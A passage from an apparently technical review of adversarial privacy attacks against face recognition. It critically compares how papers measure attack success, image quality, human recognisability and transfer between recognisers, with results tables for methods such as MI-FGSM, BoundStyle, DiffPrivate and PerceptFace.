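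| Attack with an uneven pixel budget | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| MI-FGSM, optimised through the alignment step | 68.2% | 74.6% |

The uneven-budget attack, which allows larger changes in some places than in others, is an earlier method by Parlayıcı and colleagues. The TIP-IM test used fewer photographs and a smaller budget, so its figures are best compared with each other rather than with the other rows.

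Most of MI-FGSM's loss comes from resampling. When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the realistic pipeline one at a time, MI-FGSM lost 4.7 points from cropping, 26.6 from resampling and 1.5 from rotation. It regained 1.8 points because the attack also disturbed the detector's facial landmarks. Shrinking a whole photograph from 256 pixels wide to 112 makes each output pixel cover about 2.3 original pixels. The aligned crop is only about 199 original pixels wide, so each output pixel covers 1.8 and the face is 1.28 times larger.

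The success of MI-FGSM's noise depended on exactly where the resizing sampled the picture. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling positions by half an output pixel and changed nothing else, its success against IR152 dropped by 55.5 points. The same shift lowered the uneven-budget attack's success by at most 3.5 points. In impersonation tests, it lowered AMT-GAN's success by 2.0 points and DiffAM's by 1.2.

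The fineness of the change explains that difference better than any advantage of synthesis over perturbation. In another test, Parlayıcı and colleagues made MI-FGSM compute its change on a coarse 64-by-64 grid and enlarge it. The half-pixel shift then caused an average drop of 1.2 points, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary version. A benchmark on whole photographs can therefore overstate the effectiveness of perturbations made of fine noise, whereas coarser perturbations and makeup depend much less on the sampling positions.

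TIP-IM shows the opposite error because it computes its change on an aligned crop and pastes the result back. In a comparison on whole photographs, it came last of four gradient attacks, 42.4 points behind the next. On aligned crops it scored within the range of the other three, so the choice of input changed the ranking as well as the rates.

These losses apply to evasion. For impersonation, the threshold was a larger problem than alignment. With correct thresholds, aligning the face changed AMT-GAN's impersonation success by −1.3 points (95% interval −4.2 to 1.5) and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points.

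A difference between success rates is also a poor measure of how much the input matters, because it shrinks when an attack nearly always fails or nearly always works. With a budget of 8 grey levels, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 3.2% of whole photographs, so it could lose little, and it lost 2.7 points. It lost 22.2 points at 16 levels and 5.2 at 32, where it started from 96.3%. Parlayıcı and colleagues propose comparing similarities instead:

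$$\Delta\cos = \cos_{\text{whole}} - \cos_{\text{aligned}}$$

Each term is the similarity between the protected photograph and its unaltered source. A negative value means that the aligned recogniser found a higher similarity than the whole-image test did. The value stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 across the same budgets. Because it doesn't use a threshold, it doesn't depend on the choice of FAR, but it also can't show whether a system would accept the match.

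The gap was wider on three newer recognisers that had not served as surrogates, where MI-FGSM's average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. The size of the loss on the four older ones is less certain, because it was 56% of MI-FGSM's original success in the main test but 36% when each surrogate received images prepared as its developers intended.

Attackers can avoid most of the loss by including alignment in the optimisation, as BoundStyle does with step $C$ of its formula. Doing so raised MI-FGSM's success on aligned crops from 24.4% to 74.6%. Part of the benefit comes from variety in the images, since randomly varying the image scale, with no knowledge of the alignment, recovered about half of the improvement for the uneven-budget attack.

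### Face detectors and resizing methods

Detectors draw different boxes round the same face. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They gave the attacker full access to the recogniser, ArcFace, and varied only how the image was prepared. They used 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people, seven detectors, four resizing methods and three gradient attacks: MI-FGSM, TIP-IM and LowKey, an older privacy tool. They set the threshold at a FAR of 5%, which is looser than usual and makes evasion harder.

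When the recogniser used the same detector as the attack, at least 99% of the images avoided a match. LowKey images made with the detectors MediaPipe or CenterFace succeeded only 22% of the time when the recogniser used OpenCV's detector. Other mismatches had little effect. LowKey images made with MTCNN succeeded 99% of the time when the recogniser used RetinaFace, which draws similar boxes.

Here too, success rates did not reflect all of the damage, because a tool can lose most of its safety margin before its success rate changes. When LowKey and the recogniser both used the detector MTCNN, the similarity between a LowKey image and its source was −0.58. It rose to 0.56 when the recogniser switched to Dlib, yet 96% of the images still counted as successes.

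The resizing method mattered much less, except for MI-FGSM images optimised with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. The similarity of these images to their sources stayed between 0.87 and 0.99. That attack had hardly worked even when the recogniser resized the image in the same way.

An attack can also move the detector's box. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the attacked images, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93%, and LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that their attacks worked slightly better when the detector was disturbed. They attribute the difference to Croft and colleagues having optimised their noise for a single crop, so that any shift damaged it.

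Croft and colleagues used already aligned photographs and did not study alignment, so the largest losses they report apply to systems that rely on the detector's bounding box alone. Alignment removes much of the difference between detectors. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, MI-FGSM succeeded about 25% of the time with either MTCNN or RetinaFace.

To fix this, Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's loss over nine randomly chosen ways of cropping and resizing the image. LowKey's success against OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%. But the training crops and the test detectors came from the same software library, so this doesn't show how well the method would work with an unfamiliar detector.

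The strength of their attacks is also unclear. They give maximum changes of 8 and 12, which other papers measure in grey levels, but their reported pixel error corresponds to a typical change of about 60. These can't both be right on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the typical change is about 60 levels, the near-perfect success rates come from very heavy noise.

### Choosing the pairs and counting them

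An evasion test compares the altered photograph with another image of the person. Many papers use the unaltered source image, whose similarity to itself is 1, although a face-search engine would normally hold other pictures. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested both options on CelebA-HQ. When MI-FGSM was applied to whole photographs, the altered images avoided a match with the source image 74.7% of the time and matched none of up to nine other photographs of the person 92.1% of the time.

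The second test is easier than it sounds because other photographs are less similar to begin with and the threshold is higher. A system that accepts a match with any of several photographs gives a stranger several chances to match, so it needs a stricter threshold to keep the FAR at 1%. For IR152, the threshold rose from 0.228 with one photograph to 0.322 with nine. Keeping the lower value would make the privacy tool look weaker than it is.

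The number of pairs limits how precisely anyone can state the result. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The LFW test by Shapira and colleagues used 216 pairs, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±6.7 percentage points at a rate of 50%. At BoundStyle's largest budget, MobileFace still accepted 50.2% of those pairs. The interval around that rate, about 43.5% to 56.9%, includes the 45.0% they measured for ArcFace. They kept the sample small because testing all the attack settings took roughly one GPU-day per recogniser. With 1,000 independent pairs the margin would be ±3.1 points, but pairs that share a few targets are not independent.

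Testing two attacks on the same pairs allows a more precise comparison, because only the pairs on which one succeeds and the other fails can show which is better. Suppose that one attack succeeds on 119 of 216 pairs and another on 108, a difference of 5.1 points. If only the first attack succeeded on 13 pairs and only the second on 2, the margin on that difference is ±3.4 points and the first attack is probably better. If the counts were 41 and 30, the margin would be ±7.6 points and the test would not show which attack is better. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can tell the cases apart only if a paper reports results for individual pairs or an interval for the difference.

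### Checklist for comparing two attacks

- Give both attacks the same source images and the same targets, with more than a handful of targets, and report how many pairs matched before the attack.
- Give both attacks the same surrogates and state the computation each one used. TIP-IM, for instance, tries ten candidate targets at every step, while MI-FGSM has none to try.
- Bring all finished images to the same size with the same resizing method, then detect, align and crop them as the tested system would. DiffAttack runs its diffusion model at 768 by 768 pixels, while the perturbation tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues used 256 by 256.
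- State the budget and check it on the saved files. When Parlayıcı and colleagues checked a budget of 16 grey levels, the largest change came out as 16 if they shrank the original photograph by the method used for the attack, and as 53 if they used another.
- Set the threshold on pairs of different people, using the same pipeline as the test, and publish its value. Report evasion and impersonation separately.

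## Measuring image quality and whether people still see the same person

Most papers report image quality as well as success rate, because a success rate doesn't show how an attack changed the picture. They usually use three automatic metrics, and a few also report people's judgments of the images. The metrics often give conflicting results, and none of them measures whether the face still looks like the same person.

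### Three metrics and what they reward

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the size of the pixel changes. If the source image has $N$ pixel values $x_i$ and the attacked image has values $x'_i$, then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. The root-mean-square error, the square root of the MSE, is easier to picture because it gives the typical change in grey levels. It equals $255 / 10^{\text{PSNR}/20}$, so 33.21 dB corresponds to about 5.6 levels and 24.54 dB to about 15.1.

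A pixel budget guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no value moves by more than 8 grey levels, the MSE is at most 64, and

$$\text{PSNR} \ge 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{64} = 30.07\ \text{dB}$$

Every image within a budget of 8 levels has a PSNR of at least 30.07 dB, whatever it looks like. Doubling the budget to 16 levels lowers this minimum by about 6 dB, to 24.05 dB.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time. Ahmadieh and Karimian define it as a product of three comparisons: brightness, contrast and structure. With the usual settings, the product becomes

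$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pixel value in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two versions. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, about 6.5 and 58.5 for ordinary images, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

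A calculated example shows how far the two metrics can diverge. Each alteration below has a root-mean-square error of 15 grey levels. The original window has an average value of 120, and its standard deviation measures its texture.

| Alteration | Standard deviation of the original window | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 15 levels brighter | Any | 24.6 dB | 0.99 |
| Random noise over textured hair | 40 | 24.6 dB | 0.94 |
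| Random noise over a smooth cheek | 5 | 24.6 dB | 0.33 |

SSIM is higher when an attack keeps the local pattern of light and dark. Noise on a cheek lowers it far more than noise in hair, which agrees with Yahn and colleagues' observations about visibility. But both metrics compare pixels at the same positions, so both scores fall if an attack turns the head by a few degrees, even if the result is a flawless photograph of the same person.

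Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images instead of two versions of one image. An image-classification network called Inception converts every picture into a list of features. FID then compares the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the real set $r$ and the attacked set $g$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

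FID measures how closely the overall statistics of a set of images match those of real photographs, but it doesn't compare each attacked image with its source. Suppose an attack replaced each person's photograph with that of the next person on the list. The set would contain the same pictures, so its FID would be a perfect 0, even though every picture would show the wrong person.

FID also depends on the number of images. The usual Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, and a thousand images are too few to estimate their covariance well. Smaller sets tend to produce higher FID values even when the images are equally good, so two values are comparable only if both tests used the same number of images and the same reference set.

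### Six attacks ranked three ways

Ahmadieh and Karimian report all three metrics for DiffAttack and five other methods. TIP-IM is the only one that adds pixel noise. Adv-CPG generates portraits, and DiffAIM manipulates identity with a diffusion model. The last column is calculated from the reported PSNR.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Typical pixel change |
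|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 38.73 | 33.21 dB | 0.924 | 5.6 levels |
| Adv-Diffusion | 22.58 | 28.85 dB | 0.805 | 9.2 levels |
| DiffAM | 26.10 | 20.53 dB | 0.886 | 24.0 levels |
| Adv-CPG | 26.07 | 29.99 dB | 0.897 | 8.1 levels |
| DiffAIM | 23.23 | 25.39 dB | 0.739 | 13.7 levels |
| DiffAttack | 27.58 | 24.54 dB | 0.961 | 15.1 levels |

A different method ranks first on each of the three metrics. TIP-IM has the best PSNR but the worst FID, and Adv-Diffusion has the best FID but the second-worst SSIM. DiffAttack has the best SSIM but ranks fifth of six on PSNR and FID. Adv-CPG has the best average rank, although it doesn't rank first on any metric.

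Ahmadieh and Karimian call DiffAttack's FID competitive and cite its PSNR as evidence of strong perceptual quality, but the table gives little support for either description. DiffAttack has a high SSIM and a low PSNR, as in the brightness example above. Smooth shifts in brightness or colour could therefore explain its scores, though the metrics alone can't confirm this.

The rows may also come from different tests. Ahmadieh and Karimian don't say whether they ran the rival methods themselves, and their FID for DiffAM matches the one in Sun and colleagues' paper. If they copied some rows, differences in the photographs or image size could explain part of the gaps.

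No single one of these metrics can compare perturbation and synthesis fairly, even in a carefully controlled table. PSNR favours perturbation because the perturbation budget guarantees a minimum score. A synthesis attack loses PSNR if its generator reproduces the photograph imperfectly, even before it makes any deliberate change. FID tends to favour synthesis because generative models learn to match the statistics of real images, whereas added noise can leave a similar texture on every picture. SSIM penalises natural changes of pose as well as unnatural textures. PSNR and SSIM also require a source image, which a face made from scratch does not have.

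A tester can make the comparison more informative by adding a row for the unedited reconstruction, as recommended above for success rates. This row shows how much quality the image loses from reconstruction alone. People have to judge whether the remaining difference matters to a viewer.

### Whether people notice the alteration

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that attacks without a pixel budget can still be imperceptible. The study involved 346 participants and six attacks, three that recolour images and three that use diffusion models. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, so the study provides no direct evidence about faces. One of the diffusion attacks is called DiffAttack but is unrelated to Ahmadieh and Karimian's method of the same name.

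Each participant first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. They then rated 50 unaltered pictures and 50 pictures from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures served as attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues treated an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real pictures. They checked this with an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is larger than 0.2 unless the data rule that out. An ordinary test for a difference would not have been enough, since it can miss one when too few people take part.

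All six attacks failed. In the table, "DiffAttack (objects)" is the unrelated method, and the Fréchet distance uses the FID formula with features from DINOv2, a newer network.

| Attack | Type | Rating of real pictures | Rating of attacked pictures | Gap | Attack success | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1% | 1,865 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8% | 793 |
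| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2% | 1,329 |
| DiffAttack (objects) | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2% | 696 |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8% | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2% | 147 |

AdvPP was the most convincing attack, but it still left a gap more than five times the permitted margin, and it fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of the pictures. SemanticAdv, a colour attack that only shifts hue and saturation, got a higher average rating than two of the three diffusion attacks, although Fazlija and colleagues had expected all three to look better than the colour attacks.

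The attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes, so they may have needed more visible alterations than an ordinary classifier would require. The participants also knew that some of the pictures had been altered, whereas a person scrolling past a friend's photograph isn't looking for signs of editing. The results show that using a diffusion model is not enough to make an attack imperceptible, but they don't show that every synthesis attack on a face is noticeable.

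The automatic metric, Fréchet distance, ranked the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best distance but the worst rating, and AdvPP had the opposite result. Some of this reversal is probably due to set size, since small sets tend to have larger distances. Fazlija and colleagues scored only the pictures that fooled the classifier, roughly 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP.

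Fazlija and colleagues also compared people's ratings with 15 metrics that measure an attacked picture against its original, including PSNR and SSIM. None of the 15 tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. Set size can't explain this result, because it concerns individual pictures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a metric and the people put the pictures in the same order. TOPIQ, the most consistent metric, reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but it rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three attacks.

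GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not a dependable substitute for human raters either. It gave AdvPP's pictures an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. Rating one attack's pictures with GPT-4o would have cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study, but Fazlija and colleagues suggest using it only for a first check.

### Realism and identity are separate questions

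Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as successful only if people give the attacked picture the same label as the original and find it no more altered-looking than a real picture. When the picture shows a face, the label is the person's identity, so the first condition is identity preservation and the second is realism.

A face can meet either condition without the other. A photograph of Anna covered in faint speckle still shows Anna, though it looks altered. A clean portrait of Anna with Boris's jaw and eyes may look entirely real, but her friends would not recognise her. SCOOTER measured only realism, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a face had kept its identity.

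### People and ResNet on the same kinds of edit

Shapira and colleagues tested identity preservation directly by showing 181 participants 30 pairs of faces each and asking whether the two photographs showed the same person. The pairs came from a combined pool of LFW and VGG-Face pairs. Ten pairs showed different people. The other 20 showed the same person, and one photograph in each was either unaltered or edited by BoundStyle, which searches a GAN's latent code, or DiffPrivate, which searches a diffusion model's latent code.

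The table shows people's accuracy on same-person pairs, with 95% intervals, next to the robust accuracy of the recogniser ResNet. The attacks on ResNet were white-box, and its threshold gave a false accept rate of 1% on unaltered LFW pairs.

| Attack and budget | People, both datasets | ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | About 85% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% (59.5–70.1) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
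| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% (51.5–63.1) | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% (41.8–54.6) | 70.8% | 59.6% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% (27.5–39.3) | 39.5% | 34.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% (64.2–75.5) | 98.6% | 67.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% (60.9–73.1) | 93.5% | 51.0% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% (49.0–60.8) | 71.8% | 30.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5% (48.7–60.2) | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% (41.1–53.0) | 33.8% | 17.4% |

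As BoundStyle's budget increases, people's accuracy falls at least as early as ResNet's. At the smallest budget, people lose about 20 points, while ResNet loses 5.6 on LFW and 16 on VGG-Face. At the largest budget, people judge two-thirds of the same-person pairs to be different people, and their accuracy is close to ResNet's. Many of BoundStyle's apparent successes may therefore be images that no longer look like the same person.

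At a BoundStyle budget of 2, which is below the level that Shapira and colleagues call a stress test, people already accepted fewer than half of the pairs. The study didn't include unedited GAN reconstructions, so inversion error may account for some of the drop in acceptance at low budgets.

DiffPrivate has a different pattern. At budgets of 5 and 6, ResNet does worse than people on both datasets. A likely explanation is the imperceptible pixel noise that Shapira and colleagues found in DiffPrivate's images. At smaller budgets, the results differ between the datasets. With a budget of 3, ResNet still accepts 93.5% of LFW pairs, well above the human figure, but only 51.0% of VGG-Face pairs.

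Comparing the two attacks at similar human accuracy is fairer than comparing them by budget. Human accuracy is nearly the same for BoundStyle at a budget of 2 (48.2%) and DiffPrivate at a budget of 6 (47.0%). At those settings, BoundStyle prevents ResNet from matching 29.2% of the LFW pairs, and DiffPrivate prevents it from matching 66.2%. On VGG-Face, the figures are 40.4% and 82.6%. DiffPrivate was therefore a much stronger white-box attack on ResNet for a similar loss of identity.

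The averages can put a lower limit on the number of real errors, meaning pairs that people accept and the recogniser rejects. Suppose that the combined human figure for DiffPrivate at budget 6 holds on each dataset and for images made to fool ResNet. People then accept 47.0% of the pairs, and ResNet rejects 66.2% of those from LFW. These shares add up to 113.2%, so at least 13.2% of the LFW pairs must be real errors. On VGG-Face, the minimum is 29.6%. For BoundStyle at its largest budget, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero on both datasets. There may still be many real errors, but finding them would require results for individual pairs.

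The comparison between people and machine has three limits:

- **Familiarity.** Participants were probably comparing people they didn't know well. Friends recognise a familiar face under much worse conditions, so the study may understate how much identity the edits preserve for them.
- **Recruitment.** This was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, and other groups might perform differently.
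- **Error rates.** ResNet had a fixed threshold, but people chose their own standard, and somebody who says "different" whenever in doubt will reject more same-person pairs.

The mismatch in error rates can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept 85% of same-person pairs and 15% of different-person pairs, and that their impressions of likeness follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of pair. If they became strict enough to accept only 1% of different-person pairs, they would accept only 40% of same-person pairs. It is therefore safer to compare how accuracy changes as the budget grows than to treat 64.8% and 93.5% as scores on the same test.

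### A new identity that friends can still recognise

In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to design a synthesis method that keeps the person recognisable to human viewers. They argue that friends looking at a shared photograph rarely examine the face closely, and instead recognise the person from hair, clothes, build and a rough impression of the face. Their tool, PerceptFace, changes facial details that a recogniser relies on and tries to leave that rough impression intact.

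PerceptFace works on a crop of the face. One network extracts the identity as an ArcFace embedding, and another extracts all other attributes, such as pose and background. A third, small network alters the identity embedding. A generator then draws a face from the new identity and the original attributes, and PerceptFace puts this face back into the photograph.

The choice of the new identity is a constrained search. With $z$ as the original identity, $\hat z$ as the identity of the finished face $\hat x$, and $S$ as a measure of visual likeness to the source image $x$, the goal is

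$$\max\ S(\hat x, x) \quad\text{with}\quad \cos(\hat z, z) < \tau$$

Wang and colleagues put privacy ahead of image quality because they consider a leaked identity worse than a small loss of quality. Most pixel attacks do the reverse. In training, however, both aims become penalties in a weighted sum, so, as with AdvFaces, nothing guarantees that a new photograph will satisfy the limit.

For visual likeness, Wang and colleagues start from LPIPS, a metric that compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. They add a penalty on changes to each facial region, weighted by how sensitive people were to that region in an earlier psychological study. The mouth and eyes have the largest weights (0.229 and 0.223), followed by the eyebrows, nose and skin. Removing this penalty improved LPIPS slightly, from 0.059 to 0.055, but Wang and colleagues judged the likeness worse, as one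 example face had noticeably larger eyes and another a thinner lower lip.

The weights also shifted distortion to other parts of the face. In some failed images the nose is visibly enlarged, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its low weight. An attack trained to score well on any quality metric can make its largest changes where the metric penalises them least, so a good score on that metric is weak evidence of quality.

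Results on other metrics are mixed. The table shows CelebA-HQ results for PerceptFace, the makeup attack AMT-GAN, the pixel-noise tool Fawkes, and Disguise, an earlier synthesis method meant to hide the person from human viewers as well as from face recognition. A lower LPIPS means the image looks more like the original.

| Method | LPIPS | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 0.023 | 0.980 | 36.8 dB |
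| PerceptFace | 0.058 | 0.842 | 26.7 dB |
| AMT-GAN | 0.088 | 0.863 | 21.2 dB |
| Disguise | 0.087 | 0.764 | 21.9 dB |

Wang and colleagues say that PerceptFace preserves similarity significantly better than AMT-GAN, but AMT-GAN has the higher SSIM. Fawkes scores best on all three metrics but protects far less well. Across four recognisers and two datasets, PerceptFace prevented a match for 90.7% to 98.9% of images at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%, while Fawkes ranged from 0.2% to 58.2%. The strict FAR makes it easier to prevent a match, while comparing each image with its own source makes it harder.

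The main evidence that people still recognise the person comes from a test with ten celebrities and 30 participants. Each question named a celebrity and showed nine photographs, three of that celebrity and six of other people. PerceptFace had altered one of the three. Participants had to pick out every photograph of the celebrity, and could skip anyone they didn't know. Of 564 valid answers, 513 (90.96%) included the altered photograph.

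This is closer to how friends look at pictures than Shapira and colleagues' paired comparison, and the higher rate fits the idea that familiar faces survive more alteration. But the two studies used different tasks and different photographs, so the rates don't show that PerceptFace preserves identity better than BoundStyle does. The celebrity test also has several weaknesses:

- Wang and colleagues report no comparison with unaltered versions of the same photographs. If participants would have found those 99% of the time, the tool cost about eight points, and if they would have found 91%, it cost nothing.
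- An answer counted as correct if it included the altered photograph, even if it also included pictures of other people. Somebody who selected all nine would have passed.
- Wang and colleagues favoured photographs that showed the upper body. Hair, clothes and setting remained, so participants may have recognised some celebrities with little help from the face.
- The 564 answers concern only 20 altered photographs, and each participant answered up to 20 questions, so the answers are not independent.

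In a second test, the same number of participants said which protected version of a face they would use. PerceptFace received 64.5% of 600 answers, Fawkes 27.2% and AMT-GAN 4.5%. Nobody chose either of the two earlier synthesis methods. The answers measure preference among the versions offered, which combines realism, likeness and taste, so this test can't replace a recognition test.

Wang and colleagues say that PerceptFace is unsuitable for selfies and portraits, where the face is the main subject and there is little context to help viewers recognise the person. Yet they measured most of its protection on face crops from VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, and they report no protection rate for the celebrity photographs they used to test human recognition. The evidence that protected images fool face recognition systems therefore comes from a different kind of picture than the evidence that people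 can still recognise the person.

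## Whether an attack carries over to other models and survives filtering

Privacy tools need attacks that transfer between models because they have to work against recognisers their users have never seen. Testers need them too, often to learn whether a weakness in one recogniser exists in others. An attack may also have to survive processing, because websites compress photographs and some defenders blur or clean them before comparing faces.

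### Why attacks transfer

Separately trained recognisers often share some training photographs and use similar losses, and all of them have to place photographs of one person close together and those of different people far apart. A change that lowers the similarity between two photographs on one recogniser therefore tends to lower it on another, though by less.

A simplified model shows what extra surrogates add. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the similarity computed by recogniser $k$ shifts by about $g_k \cdot \delta$, where $g_k$ is its gradient. Suppose that each gradient is the sum of a part $c$ that all recognisers share and a part $s_k$ that only one has, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. If every $s_k$ has length $\|s\|$, a change of length 1 along the average gradient of $m$ surrogates shifts the similarity on an unseen recogniser by

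$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2/m}}$$

The shift on each surrogate is $\sqrt{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2/m}$. With illustrative lengths of 1 for the shared part and 3 for the individual parts, the effects are:

| Surrogates | Effect on each surrogate | Effect on an unseen recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 0.69 |

Averaging across surrogates cancels some of what is peculiar to each one. The attack becomes weaker on the surrogates and stronger on other models, but each extra surrogate helps less than the one before. Huang's results for AdvFaceGAN followed this pattern, with a large gain from one surrogate to four and almost none from four to eight. Real attacks take many steps and limit the size of the change, so this simplified analysis only shows the direction of the effect.

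Averaging over surrogates can't cancel a quirk they all share, such as one from a common training set. Adding surrogates can also reduce transfer if they bring in unrelated features. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, protect photographs against face-swapping models, which put one person's face into a picture of another. These models contain a network that extracts the person's identity, much as a recogniser does, so an attack made on recognisers can disrupt them. With eight ArcFace networks as surrogates, the attack succeeded 79.6% of the time against a face-swapping model called MegaGAN. When the researchers added other face-swapping models to the surrogates, success fell to 50.2%. They note that face-swapping models vary widely in architecture and training data.

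### The argument for coarse, visible edits

Many papers on synthesis attacks predict that visible edits will transfer better than pixel noise. One reason is that noise can cancel out. If an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 grey levels, averaging them removes the change, whereas a shadow that darkens all four by 8 levels survives. In signal processing, the alternating pattern is called a high-frequency change and the shadow a low-frequency one. Recognisers resize images and combine neighbouring pixels in different ways, so a high-frequency pattern tuned to one recogniser may vanish in another.

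The other reason is that any accurate recogniser must respond to the shape of a face, so an edit to the jaw or nose should move the embedding in all of them. Accuracy depends less on responding to a particular pattern of faint noise.

This argument has two problems. First, developers train recognisers to tolerate changes of lighting, pose and expression, so many visible edits should have little effect. An edit that no recogniser can tolerate may have turned the face into somebody else's. Second, perturbation attacks can also make coarse changes, as Parlayıcı and colleagues showed by running MI-FGSM on a coarse grid. The argument therefore supports synthesis only when the generative model makes coarse changes, and DiffPrivate, for example, also makes finer ones.

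Lyu and colleagues tested this fairly directly by running pixel noise and relighting separately with the same eight surrogates. Their relighting network is controlled by nine numbers that describe the direction and strength of the light, and the attack could adjust seven of them. The pixel budgets were 0.02 and 0.05 of the full range, or about 5 and 13 grey levels. An attack succeeded if the person's original photograph was no longer the closest match to the swapped face among 1,000 photographs.

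| Face-swapping model | No attack | Noise, 5 levels | Noise, 13 levels | Relighting | Relighting and noise, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 44.4% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 52.3% | 69.9% |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 36.6% | 58.8% | 49.6% | 81.1% |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 88.7% | 95.4% | 72.6% | 97.0% |
| Diffface | 0.9% | 46.2% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 90.2% |

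Relighting, with only seven adjustable numbers, beat the weaker noise on four of the five models, but the stronger noise beat relighting on three. The low figure for strong noise on Diffface may be an error, because the swapped face was less similar to the person than with weak noise, which indicates a stronger attack. Combining relighting and noise worked best on every model.

These results support the argument for coarse edits, but only indirectly for face recognition, because the attacks targeted face-swapping models. In a separate test on the recognisers CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace, the combined attack lowered the similarity between each photograph and its attacked version by about 0.98, nearly the full distance from 1 to 0. Lyu and colleagues don't report how much of the drop came from relighting and how much from noise.

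Lyu and colleagues also found that smoother noise transferred better. Their attack averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels, using a narrower area in smooth parts of the image because noise would be more visible there. Without this step, the combined attack succeeded against MegaGAN only 16.3% of the time, less often than relighting alone. The combined search could have matched relighting alone by leaving the pixels unchanged, so it must have settled on a poor solution. They suggest that it got stuck in a local optimum, which is less likely when the search adjusts only the lighting.

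### Perturbation and synthesis in DiffAttack's results

Ahmadieh and Karimian compare DiffAttack with ten other methods at a nominal FAR of 1%. For the most relevant methods, the table gives the averages they reported and two averages calculated from their results, one for FaceNet and one for the other three recognisers (IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace). Each figure combines FFHQ and CelebA-HQ.

| Method | How it changes the image | Reported average | FaceNet | Other three |
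|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | Pixel noise | 41.41% | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| TIP-IM | Pixel noise | 50.04% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| Adv-Diffusion | Edit with a diffusion model | 57.14% | 31.9% | 65.6% |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup with a GAN | 61.20% | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| P3-Mask | Pixel noise, one mask per person | 69.58% | 57.3% | 73.7% |
| DiffAM | Makeup with a diffusion model | 74.49% | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| Adv-CPG | Generated portrait | 79.65% | 63.2% | 85.0% |
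| DiffAIM | Identity edit with a diffusion model | 82.85% | 66.2% | 88.6% |
| DiffAttack | Edit with a diffusion model | 84.86% | 62.6% | 92.3% |

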